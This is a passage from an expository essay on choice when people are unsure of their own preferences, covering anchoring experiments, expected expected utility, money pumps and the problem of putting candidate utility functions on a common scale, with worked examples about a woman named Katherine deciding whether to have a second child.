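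A dispute over another replication shows how hard such results are to interpret. Fabio Tufano and co-authors revisited the anchoring experiments and found a smaller effect, according to the Nottingham School of Economics. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that their data were too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. The difference between the anchor groups was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the margin of error reached up to 0.64. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room to measure differences.

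Maniadis and other co-authors later combined 53 studies and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early reports. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. Anchors therefore probably affect the prices people state, but it would be rash to conclude from the business students' answers that people have no idea what a keyboard is worth to them.

Even in the original experiments, the anchor changed how much money students wanted for enduring a noise but had little effect on how they ranked it against other annoyances. After pricing the long noises, students with high and low anchors gave a five-minute one similar ranks among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. An anchor also affected trades that didn't involve money, changing how long a noise people would endure to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade (82 seconds in one group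 and 162 in the other). So people may know the order of their preferences and still have only a vague idea of the rate at which they would trade one thing for another. Decision theory needs such rates to assign utilities.

### Why consistent choices do not show self-knowledge

The anchoring study shows that people's choices can fit together even when they don't know what they want. More than 95 per cent of the business students put a higher price on the better of two wines, whatever their social security numbers. In the first noise experiment, people asked for an average of 28 cents for 10 seconds of noise, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. An economist who saw only one anchor group would find a sensible pattern and might conclude that these prices reflected how much people valued silence.

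Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with a student whose number ends in 25. Suppose she finds any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for an ordinary wine, and $10 to $50 for a better one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she happens to say yes. To be consistent, she must now value the better wine at more than $25, and she does. If she remembers all her answers and respects transitivity, nobody can run a money pump on her. But her prices depend on an answer that could easily have been no. Her consistency shows that she remembers and sticks to her earlier choices, not that she looked up a value she already had.

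Other evidence suggests that choosing can change what people like. In a classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Critics pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because the first ratings are imprecise and the choice reveals which item the person already liked slightly more. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid this problem and still found an effect. People's later choices may therefore be consistent partly because the first choice changed what they like.

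If consistency did measure a general ability to know one's preferences, people who were consistent in one setting should tend to be consistent in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers in China with the same people's choices in an experiment. Each customer decided 22 times how to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. For each setting, the researchers scored how close each person's choices came to maximising some utility function. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers, consistency was moderately correlated across three experimental tasks.

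Simple rules can also produce consistency. Someone who always puts half her tokens in each account will get a perfect consistency score, even if she has never thought about how much risk she likes. But a shopper who knows her tastes well may look inconsistent because she wants different food in summer and winter. Chen and colleagues found that seasons and discounts affected consistency in the supermarket.

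### Asking people how sure they are

Most of these experiments infer uncertainty from odd behaviour, but in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people about it directly. A participant might state what sure amount would be just as good as a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize. The researchers then asked how certain she was that her true valuation lay within a narrow range around her answer, and many people were far from certain.

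These reports predicted behaviour. People commonly overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and the less certain participants did so more strongly. Enke and Graeber suggest that an unsure person mixes her rough sense of the problem with some middling default:

chance as treated = weight × actual chance + (1 − weight) × default

For example, if a person gives the stated chance a weight of 0.6 and her default is 50 per cent, she treats a 10 per cent chance as 26 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 74 per cent. Someone less sure of herself gives it a lower weight, so her answers are closer to the middle. When the researchers made the lotteries more complicated, people became less certain and their valuations moved further towards the middle.

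This is the best evidence for noise, and it shows that noise can push answers in a predictable direction as well as scatter them. The same idea might explain some anchoring. Suppose a keyboard is worth $40 to someone who gives that value a weight of 0.6 and gives the anchor, her default, the remaining 0.4. She will offer $28 after an anchor of $10 and $60 after an anchor of $90. A stable preference could then produce large anchoring effects, although the formula does not explain why the first of three anchors should outweigh the latest. Psychologists still disagree about how anchors work. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that people start at the anchor and adjust their answer too little.

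However, Enke and Graeber's measure is not quite a measure of preference uncertainty. Their participants presumably all preferred more money to less, and much of their difficulty may have been in working out what a given chance was worth. The same pattern appeared when people estimated probabilities that had a correct answer regardless of taste. The question about a "true valuation" also presupposes that the participant has one. A participant who had constructed her price a moment earlier could still report being 60 per cent sure of it.

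### The inner rational agent

Economists often judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If people's choices vary with anchors or the wording of a question, economists have to decide which choices count. Behavioural economists commonly try to work out what a person would choose if she made no errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have given no reason to believe such an agent exists.

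Infante and colleagues' main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They imagine a customer with unlimited intelligence, attention and self-control. She might still feel more like eating cake when it is at the front. She would not be misinformed or reasoning badly, because logic does not determine how much she should want cake. Removing her errors would therefore not reveal a single preference that holds wherever the cake is.

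The noise experiments raise the same difficulty. Leaving out the anchor is not enough to find the true price of the noise, because the order of the questions also matters. Students who priced noises of increasing length asked for $7.15 to hear the longest, while those who started with the longest asked for $5.16. Asking each person about only one noise does not solve the problem either. People's first prices were $3.78 for a noise of 100 seconds and $5.16 for one of 600 seconds. This difference of $1.38 is less than half the difference when the same people priced both lengths in turn. It is hard to say which of these methods is free of error.

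The best reply is that economists can correct mistakes without assuming a complete set of error-free preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended correcting preferences along these lines in *On the Econ Within* (2016). If a shopper picks cinnamon-apple jam and the experimenter gives her grapefruit, we can say she did not get what she chose without a theory of her inner self. The students' regret about their posters is also some evidence that they made a mistake by their own standards. This reply is convincing where a person would recognise the error herself, but it does not resolve cases like the cafeteria, where the customer may be equally happy with her choice either way.

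Economists can also reply that unstable answers are compatible with stable tastes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, describe a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to estimate them from experience. If she has always eaten two foods together, she cannot easily tell how much each added to her enjoyment, and a surprise about one will change her opinion of the other. Her evaluations may shift and even contradict each other, as if she were constructing them. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, point out that it takes effort for people to work out what something is worth to them. The usual methods for eliciting prices reward people for stating their valuation honestly, but may give them little reason to work it out.

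Both models assume that the person has a fixed value to discover, so they show only that construction is not the sole explanation. They also fit some experiments better than others. A student might well not bother to work out what a keyboard is worth to her, but it is harder to say what more she could learn about a noise she has just heard, and the anchor groups' prices for the noise did not converge over nine rounds.

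In that case, the range of acceptable prices that Ariely and colleagues describe looks more like incomplete preferences than uncertainty. Suppose one student is unsure whether a wine is worth $10 or $25 to her, while for another student no exact figure in that range is correct. Both may accept the first price they hear, but only the unsure student could be wrong about the wine's value to her.

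## Choosing by the average of one's possible utility functions

A student who is unsure whether a bottle of wine is worth $10 or $25 to her may still have to decide whether to buy it for $15. If she thinks the two values equally likely, she could act on their average, $17.50, and buy the bottle. She would reason the same way if she knew her tastes but was unsure which of two wines the bottle contained.

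Under the rule that Schulz proposes in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, an agent reasons this way about her whole utility function. She ranks her options by their expected expected utility, or EEU:

EEU(a) = Σ_i Σ_s P(u_i) × P(s) × u_i(a, s)

The signs Σ_i and Σ_s mean that she adds up the terms for every candidate utility function u_i and every possible state of the world s. P(u_i) is her credence that u_i is her utility function, P(s) is her credence that the world is in state s, and u_i(a, s) is the utility that u_i gives to the outcome of option a in that state. She can work out the option's ordinary expected utility under each function, as in the bus example, and then average the results, weighting each by her credence in that function.

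Multiplying P(u_i) by P(s) assumes that her tastes are independent of the facts about the world, so that learning about one would not change her beliefs about the other. Schulz makes this assumption for simplicity, and it is sometimes false.

Suppose Katherine is choosing between keeping her family as it is (A) and having a second child (B), and leave aside any doubts about the world. She has a credence of 0.4 that she strongly prefers A, in which case A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 0. She has a credence of 0.6 that she mildly prefers B, in which case A is worth 0 and B is worth 4. Then:

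EEU(A) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

EEU(B) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

The rule picks A, although she probably prefers B. It would pick A whenever the credence that she prefers A is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The calculation assumes that the 10 and the 4 are on the same scale, which is a substantial assumption because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary.

Schulz mentions a case of this kind, in which Katherine has reason to think that a wish for another child would be weak and a wish not to have one would be strong. The risk of having the child could then outweigh the greater probability that she wants it. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple argument for expected utility that also applies here. A good rule should take into account everything an act might lead to, not only the most likely result, and should give more weight to what is more likely. If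 Katherine acted on her more likely preference, she would ignore both the 40 per cent chance that she was wrong and how bad the mistake would be for her.

### From adaptive utility to expected expected utility

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced a theory of this kind in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) explains that standard decision theory lets people change their probabilities when they receive new information but has no way for them to change their utilities. In Cyert and DeGroot's theory, the utility function depends on an unknown quantity, about which a person has credences. After each experience, she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, then revises those credences.

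They hoped this would explain the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's choices fit no single utility function. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, doubts the explanation because it could work only if people learned something about their tastes merely by being offered the gambles. Houlding objects similarly to another of their examples, in which someone selling a house receives an offer at the asking price and no longer wants to sell at that price.

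Adaptive utility was mainly a theory of repeated choice. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes trying different brands as an investment in information about one's own preferences. Houlding reports that Erdem and Keane tested this idea on three years of detergent purchases in the United States. A model of shoppers who take the value of learning into account fitted the data slightly better than one of shoppers who buy whatever currently seems best.

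Computer scientists applied the same mathematics to a different problem, in which a program has to make decisions for a user. The user may know exactly what she wants, but the program has only partial information about her preferences. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treats her utility function as a random draw from a known distribution. Its method chooses questions to ask her, one at a time, and stops when it has found the best decision. Boutilier (2003) used the name "expected expected utility" and warned that the resulting decisions depend on how each utility function is written down.

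Houlding returned to people who are unsure of their own preferences. In one example from the thesis, a shopper has often eaten apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she has to buy it before she can taste it. Houlding calls the unknown feature that fixes her preferences her "state of mind" and assumes that she cannot choose it, just as she cannot decide to like bananas more. Houlding and Coolen (2011) developed the foundations further in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*. Schulz reached a similar rule from the philosophy of rational choice, where the main concern is a single decision, like Katherine's, that may allow no second attempt.

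### Why averaging is coherent

In a one-off choice, an agent who averages over her possible utility functions acts exactly like someone who is certain of the average. To see why, note that the EEU formula is a sum, so she can add its terms in any order. If she averages over the utility functions first, she gets one number for each outcome:

ū(a, s) = Σ_i P(u_i) × u_i(a, s)

A rule that assigns a number to each outcome is a utility function, so ū is one too. Putting it into the formula gives:

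EEU(a) = Σ_s P(s) × ū(a, s)

This is the ordinary expected utility of option a for an agent whose utility function is ū.

Her ranking of options therefore meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It is complete and transitive because every option has a number, and numbers are ordered. A gamble that yields L with probability p and otherwise M has the value p × EEU(L) + (1 − p) × EEU(M). Independence holds because, if two such gambles share p and M, replacing M with the same option in both changes their values by the same amount and so cannot affect which is better. Continuity holds because the value of a gamble between a better and a worse option moves smoothly from one option's value to the other's as the probability changes.

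In the holiday example, suppose Katherine is sure that Cardiff is worth 1 to her and Amsterdam 0, but thinks Bangkok is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.5. If she chooses by the average, 0.7, she will give up Bangkok for a ticket with a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, but will refuse one with a 65 per cent chance. Someone who was sure that Bangkok was worth 0.7 would do the same, so an observer could not tell from these choices that Katherine was unsure.

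She is also safe from money pumps. She pays for a swap only if it leaves her better off according to ū, even after the fee. A series of such swaps cannot bring her back to where she started with less money, because that outcome has a lower ū than her starting point. She may still reverse a choice when her credences change. The shopper might pay to exchange her apple for a banana, taste it, and pay to change back. This costs her money, but nobody could have predicted the loss, and the first exchange gave her a chance of finding something better.

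*Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* distinguishes several ways of taking an expectation when someone is unsure about both the facts and the right standard of evaluation, and shows that they involve different attitudes to risk. The order of averaging can change the result if a standard ranks gambles by something other than expected utility. Schulz's formula avoids this problem because every candidate function is an ordinary utility function.

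The proof is a problem for the preference-first reading. If having a utility function just means ranking options in a certain way, and Katherine ranks them by ū, then ū seems to be her utility function, and it is unclear what she was uncertain about. Houlding answers that ū represents how she ranks her options while she is unsure of her tastes, and that her true preferences are distinct from that ranking. A defender of the preference-first reading could accept this only by pointing to another ranking, such as the one she would have if her doubts were gone. The deliberative reading has less trouble, since it allows Katherine to have real utilities that her present choices do not reveal.

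### Following the likelier preference

A simpler rule would be to choose whichever of two options the agent more probably prefers. This rule uses only rankings and credences, not utilities, so it avoids the problem of scale. But it can lead an agent to choose in a circle, even if she is certain that her preferences are not circular.

Suppose she thinks that one of the following rankings is hers, and that all are equally likely:

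- A first, then B, then C
- B first, then C, then A
- C first, then A, then B

A is above B in two of the three rankings, so her credence that she prefers A to B is 2/3. Her credence is also 2/3 that she prefers B to C, and 2/3 that she prefers C to A. If she starts with A, she will pay a little to swap it for C, then pay to swap C for B, and then pay to swap B for A. She now has A again and has paid three fees. She doesn't know which ranking is hers, but under all three she would rather have kept A and the money, so she can be certain that the trades left her worse off by her own standards.

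Averaging prevents this. If each ranking gives 2 to its top option, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last, all three options average 1. The agent is indifferent between them and will not pay for any swap. If she thinks one of the possible preferences would be much stronger than the others, the averages will differ but still put the options in a single order.

The cycle has the same structure as the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The agent's three possible rankings take the place of three voters. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) draw a similar comparison between voters and moral theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another.

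The agent could avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing the first swap. But then she would break the rule, which requires her to accept each swap she is offered. The rule also gives no answer if she can choose freely among all three options, since for each one there is another that she probably prefers. Schulz cites a more general result by Ittay Nissan-Rozen, who proved, under certain further assumptions, that a constraint of this kind can hold only in a few trivial cases.

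She could instead pick the utility function she thinks is most likely to be hers and use it for every choice. Writers on moral uncertainty call the corresponding rule for moral theories "My Favourite Theory". Her choices would be coherent because they would all follow one function. In the example of the second child, she would choose B, which she has a 0.6 probability of preferring.

But this answer depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose Katherine realises that if she does want a second child, B may be worth either 3.9 or 4.1 to her, and she gives each value a credence of 0.3. Her most likely utility function, with a credence of 0.4, is now the one on which she prefers A, so under the rule she should switch to A, even though she is as confident as before that she wants a second child. The average value of B is still 2.4, so the change makes no difference if she maximises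 EEU.

### What coherence leaves out

Someone who is coherent may still get little of what she wants. If Katherine chooses A, then by her own estimate there is a 60 per cent chance that she really prefers a second child and ends up with 0 when she could have had 4. She will do worse still if her credences are badly wrong. A person who is 95 per cent confident of the wrong utility function can choose consistently and still regret almost everything she picks.

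Averaging can favour an option that the agent knows is not her favourite. Suppose Katherine could also foster a child for a while (C), which would be worth 6 to her if she strongly prefers A and 3 if she mildly prefers B. Its average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, higher than that of A or B. Yet A would be better for her if she prefers her family as it is, and B would be better if she wants a second child. People accept similar compromises when unsure of the facts. Someone who does not know whether it will rain may take a light jacket, although she is certain that either a raincoat or no coat would turn out better.

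Coherence also does not explain why the weights should be the agent's credences. Katherine could give a weight of 0.9 to the function she thinks less likely, and nobody could pump money from her as long as she kept to these weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should combine its members' preferences. It bears on Katherine's case because, as Dietrich and Jabarian point out in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, uncertainty about value is formally like uncertainty about which person one will be. Applied to her, the theorem implies, roughly, that if she is coherent and respects every preference on which all her candidate functions agree, she must maximise some weighted sum of them, but it does not specify the weights.

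Houlding tries to settle the weights by applying the axioms of expected utility a second time. The agent must rank gambles whose prizes combine a reward with a state of mind, such as getting a banana while being someone who loves bananas. If her rankings satisfy the axioms, her tastes become one more feature of the outcome, and her credences about them enter the average as they would for any other feature. This assumption is demanding because nobody can offer her such a gamble, since no one can hand out her state of mind as a prize. Houlding also admits that if she could rank every combination directly, the theory would lose much of its purpose, since it was meant for people who don't know their preferences.

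Schulz suggests that there may also be an argument from the long run. Over many decisions, an agent who is uncertain about her preferences would tend to gain an amount close to the EEU of what she chooses. This is more convincing for someone who faces many unrelated questions of taste, where mistakes can cancel out, than for someone who faces the same question repeatedly. If Katherine could choose A a hundred times without learning anything, she would get 10 every time or 0 every time, depending on which utility function is hers, so her average gain would never be close to 4.

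Schulz reports Nissan-Rozen's concern that theories of this kind may attribute the wrong sort of motivation to the agent. One might say that Katherine should have a child because she wants one, not because of a calculation about what she may want. This resembles Marcus's example of Issa, who fetches ice cream because her roommate tells her that she wants it. Schulz replies that he finds the reasoning entirely natural. It does seem natural in small matters, such as ordering a dish one will probably like. If it seems colder in Katherine's case, that may be because people hope to be sure of what they want before having a child, and averaging is a way to decide when they are unsure.

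The rule also cannot account for the possibility that Katherine's preferences are incomplete. She might have a credence of 0.3 that no single utility function represents her preferences, and the formula provides no way to include that 0.3. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, similarly object that the dominant views about choice under uncertainty about values cannot handle an agent who has some credence in an indeterminate theory. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preferences. More than one option can then be permissible, whereas averaging would usually select just one.

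### Uncertainty about the probabilities

Katherine may also doubt her credences of 0.4 and 0.6. If she needs credences about her preferences because she does not know them, she seems to need credences about those credences when she is unsure of them too, and so on without end. *What to do when you don't know what to do when you…* (Sepielli 2014) discusses a regress of this kind for moral uncertainty.

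One extra level of doubt is easy to handle. Suppose she is unsure whether her credence that she strongly prefers A should be 0.4 or 0.2, and finds these equally plausible. She can average them to get 0.3, which gives A a value of 3 and B a value of 2.8. She could remove a third or fourth level the same way. The calculation fails only if every level depends on a further one, because then she has no number to start from.

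The same regress threatens ordinary expected utility. The person choosing between walking and taking the bus can doubt her credence in heavy traffic, and then doubt how much to doubt it. If Schulz is right to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, and the traveller may stop at some point and act on the credences she has, then Katherine may too. This argument defends the comparison between tastes and facts, but it does not explain what entitles either person to stop.

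Schulz also notes that higher-order uncertainty may be connected to high stakes. He had explored this idea in *Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* (2017). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper links higher-level goods to higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that one knows something. On a view like this, Katherine might have to examine her credences more carefully before having a child than before choosing a jam.

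She can often stop because more precision would not change her decision. With the original utilities, A is the better choice at any credence above 2/7, so she does not need to know whether the right figure is 0.35 or 0.5. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes a similar point about programs that ask users what they want. They can usually find the best decision without fully knowing the user's preferences, and they can ignore information that isn't worth the effort of obtaining.

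Another response is to consider a range of probabilities for the utility functions and choose the option with the highest worst-case average. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, describe a shopper called Hannah who wavers between two jackets. Jacket A is worth 0.9 to her on one utility function and 0.4 on the other, while jacket B is worth 0.5 on both. If the function that favours A has a probability of at least one half, A's average is at least 0.65, so the rule picks A. If nothing is known about the probability, A's average could be as low as 0.4, and the rule picks B. Hu and colleagues think Hannah's past purchases make it more reasonable to assume the narrower range. They treat her preferences as varying at random, for instance with her mood, but the same calculation works for someone who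 has a fixed preference and does not know it.

This cautious rule can favour tossing a coin over choosing either option. Suppose Katherine knows only that the probability that she strongly prefers A is between 0.1 and 0.5. At worst, A has an average utility of 1 and B an average of 2, so the rule favours B over A. But if she tossed a coin to decide between them, the average would be at least 2.3, because the probabilities that are bad for one option are good for the other. Preferring the coin toss to both options violates the independence condition, so the proof that averaging is coherent no longer applies.

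### When tastes and facts are correlated

Houlding gives an example in which tastes and facts are not independent. A customer has time to visit only one of two cake shops and has to buy whatever it is selling. One always sells chocolate cake, and the other sells either carrot cake or sponge cake. She does not know which of those two she prefers. If the owner of the second shop picks the cake at random, what is on sale does not depend on the customer's tastes. But if the owner is good at guessing what the day's customers will like, carrot cake is more likely to be on sale if she prefers it.

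This can change which cake she should choose. Suppose chocolate is worth 6 to her, whichever of carrot and sponge she prefers is worth 10, and the other is worth 0. She thinks it equally likely that she prefers carrot or sponge, and equally likely that the second shop has carrot or sponge. If these are independent, she has a one in two chance of finding the cake she prefers there, so the visit is worth 5 on average and she should choose chocolate. If the owner guesses her preference correctly four times out of five, the visit is worth 8 on average and she should go to the second shop. Her credences about her tastes and about the cakes, taken separately, are the same in both cases.

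To allow for this, she must replace P(u_i) × P(s) in the formula with P(u_i and s), her credence that u_i is her utility function *and* the world is in state s. Every option still gets a single number, so her ranking is still complete and transitive. However, the average utility of a cake may now depend on where she finds it. If carrot cake is on sale in the second shop, its presence there is evidence that she likes it, so its average utility is 8. If a friend who knew nothing about her tastes gave her a slice of the same cake, its average utility would be 5. An observer who ignored her uncertainty might think she cared which shop a cake came from.

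Sometimes she can restore independence by describing the world in more detail. In another of Houlding's examples, a kiosk sells either ice cream or hot dogs depending on the weather its manager expects, and the customer's own preference depends on the weather too. So the food on sale is evidence about what she wants. Once she knows the weather, though, the manager's choice gives her no further evidence about her tastes.

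An agent's choice may also be evidence of what she prefers. Schulz sets this possibility aside but notes that his theory could follow either of two established approaches. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option using the credences the agent would have if she learned that she had chosen it. If agreeing to a second child would make Katherine 90 per cent confident that she wanted one, the average for B would rise from 2.4 to 3.6. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of her choice. Since agreeing to have a child would not cause her to have wanted one already, the average would stay at 2.4. But having the child might cause her to want it afterwards, and then a causal decision theorist must decide whether her present or her future tastes should count.

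## Comparing utility functions that have no common scale

Katherine has a credence of 0.4 in a utility function that assigns 10 to keeping her family as it is (A) and 0 to having a second child (B), and a credence of 0.6 in one that assigns 0 to A and 4 to B. Averaging favours A by 4 to 2.4. But the unit of each function is arbitrary, and she could multiply the second one by 3 without changing how it ranks any option or gamble. B would then average 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, while A would still average 4. Averaging would then favour B, although her credences and both functions' rankings have not changed.

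*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the arbitrary zero does not affect the choice. If Katherine adds 100 to every number in the second function, both averages rise by 60, so only the sizes of the differences matter. With these credences, A has the higher average if a preference for A would be more than 1.5 times as strong as a preference for B. So she has to compare the strengths of two possible preferences, only one of which she has.

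When there is only one utility function, any convention about the unit will do. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a utility function by the weights it gives to different features of an outcome, and uses two conventions. In the first, the weights add up to 1, and in the second, their squares do. Both represent the same preferences, but they can lead to different averages. Suppose there are two features, and one function gives all the weight to one of them while another weights both equally. The equal weights are 0.5 each under the first convention and about 0.71 each under the second. Switching from the first convention to the second therefore gives the equal-weight function about 41 per cent more influence on the average, while the other function stays the same.

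### Equal ranges and equal variances

One remedy is to rescale the candidate functions so that the gap in utility between the best and worst options is the same in each. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls this max-min normalisation. If A and B are the only options, each function gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. The averages are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. With two options, this method always favours the more probable preference, even if that preference would be weak, so Katherine's belief that a preference for A would be strong makes no difference.

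With more options, the result depends on which ones Katherine includes. Suppose she adds moving to Australia, which is worth 5 under the first function and −16 under the second, because if she wants another child she also wants to stay near her parents. The range of the second function grows from 4 to 20, so the gap between A and B shrinks to a fifth of the range. A now averages 0.88, B 0.6 and Australia 0.2. Adding Australia therefore means that Katherine should switch from B to A, even though she would never move there.

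A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that nobody should be able to rig the average by adding impossible outcomes that one function rates as extremely good or bad. Katherine could include only outcomes she can bring about. But then, if the move depends on a job offer, losing the offer could change whether she should have a child.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving all the utility functions the same variance, because this most plausibly gives people or moral theories "equal say". Variance is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean, so it depends on all the options, not just the best and worst.

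Dividing each utility function by the square root of its variance makes the result depend on how Katherine counts her options. Suppose her third option is moving to the coast, which is worth 5 under the first function and −1 under the second. B then beats A by 1.11 to 0.98. If she instead lists three equally attractive coastal towns separately, A beats B by 1.26 to 1.24. Scaling both functions to equal ranges would favour B in both cases. She could give similar options less weight, but then she would need a way to measure similarity.

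*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, another post on the search for a principled way to rescale each function, concedes that the work "in a certain sense" failed. It is also odd to aim for equal say among one person's possible desires. Voters may deserve equal influence, but at most one of Katherine's two hypotheses about her desires is true, and she has no duty to be fair to the other. If she believes that one describes a strong desire and the other a weak one, equalising them discards that belief.

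### A shared reference point

Katherine could instead look for two outcomes, such as a weekend away and a weekend at home, whose difference in value to her is the same whichever hypothesis is true. She needs two because a single outcome would fix only the zero of each scale, not the unit.

Suppose the 10 and the 4 are measured in weekends away. She could also measure them in concerts. A weekend away is worth one concert to her if she prefers A and three if she prefers B, so the 10 becomes 10 concerts and the 4 becomes 12. Measuring in weekends therefore favours A, while measuring in concerts favours B. Nothing in either utility function determines whether it is a weekend or a concert that has the same value under both.

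A bad choice of unit can lead to a puzzle like the one in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. Someone can help either one human or two elephants, and thinks it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human or a quarter as much. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants is worth 1 instead, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25. Whichever option she uses as the unit, the other seems better.

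The choice of unit can change the result enormously. In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function*, a discussion on the same forum, a participant considers two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, human and chicken lives have the same value. Under the other, a human life is worth a million times as much. If the unit is a human life, the expected value of a human life is about twice that of a chicken's. If the unit is a chicken's life, it is about 500,000 times as great.

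Another participant suggests asking how much money one would pay under each hypothesis. When someone objects that this only makes the dollar the unit, the participant replies that the real unit is effort and, ultimately, one's own pleasure and pain. That answer works better for Katherine than for someone comparing humans with chickens, because she has little reason to think a headache would hurt more if she wanted a second child. Money is a less suitable unit, since she might value it more if she wanted a larger family.

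### Judging from a single standpoint

Schulz suggests in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* that Katherine may already have a common scale. A person who wonders whether she prefers something greatly or only slightly plausibly measures both possibilities on the same scale, because she evaluates all her options from a single standpoint. Schulz also draws on Jacob Ross's idea that attitudes such as disappointment can be warranted to different degrees. Katherine could imagine having the child and learning that she had preferred A, then imagine choosing A and learning that she had preferred having the child. If the first discovery would warrant more than 1.5 times as much disappointment as the second, she should choose A.

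This answer requires strength of preference to be real. On the deliberative reading it can be, because utilities are attitudes that Katherine consults. On the preference-first reading, each hypothesis only describes how she ranks options and gambles, so the underlying scale measures nothing unless she also ranks gambles over her own states of mind, which Houlding had to assume she does.

Even if the scale is real, Katherine may misjudge how strong her preferences are on it. In the experiments with unpleasant noises, people ranked annoyances fairly consistently but were easily swayed about how much of one they would trade for another. But she does not need an exact figure. If she is confident that a preference for A would be two or three times as strong as a preference for B, the remaining vagueness does not affect her choice.

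The comparison is harder if the mother is also unsure how intensely she feels things in general. She may suspect that if she wants another child, it is because motherhood has made her feel everything more intensely. Weekends, concerts, headaches and disappointments would then all matter more to her, so she could not use any of them as a fixed unit. Her choices between gambles would not reveal the change either, because all the differences in utility would have grown in the same proportion.

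Such cases seem unusual, and the problem is generally milder within one person than between moral theories. Katherine's hypotheses differ about children but match on most other things, so it is simpler to suppose that those other things matter equally under both than that a difference in one desire rescales all the rest. A moral theory concerned only with suffering and one based on duties may have no such common ground. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, argues that theories of moral value can generally be compared, but accepts that some plausible theories may not be precisely comparable.

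*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) proposes replacing the value a moral theory assigns to an option with how much the agent desires that option, supposing the theory is true. The theories can then be compared using one person's desires. This is less useful to Katherine, because she is unsure what her desires are.

### Several ways to take an average

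Even if Katherine finds a common scale, she must decide what to average when she is uncertain about both the facts and her tastes. In *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian show that "maximise expected value" can mean several different rules.

A shopper who has never tasted a banana thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be hers. A banana is worth 4 to her under one and 0 under the other. She could instead buy a scratch card with an even chance of winning a chocolate bar. Under both functions, the chocolate bar is worth 4 and winning nothing is worth 0. Each purchase gives her an even chance of 4 or 0, but with the banana she is unsure of her own taste, while with the card she is unsure whether she will win. She dislikes risk under both functions, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1 to her, less than the average of 2.

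| Rule | Method | Banana | Scratch card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Value each option under each function, then average over the functions | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Average the values of the final outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | Treat all the uncertainty as one gamble and value it under each function | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Take each outcome in turn and value the uncertainty about taste as a gamble | 1 | 2 |

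The standard rule penalises only risks about the facts, so it favours the banana. The reverse rule penalises only risks about taste, so it favours the card. The ex-post rule penalises neither kind of risk and the ex-ante rule penalises both, and the shopper is indifferent under either of these two.

Dietrich and Jabarian do not choose between the rules, but they suggest, as a natural default, that an agent who is certain which attitude to risk is correct should also take that attitude in her overall evaluation. The shopper dislikes risk under both functions, so this supports the ex-ante rule, the only one of the four that penalises both kinds of risk. That seems right for her, since someone who dislikes gambling on a prize has no obvious reason to be relaxed about gambling on whether she will enjoy it.

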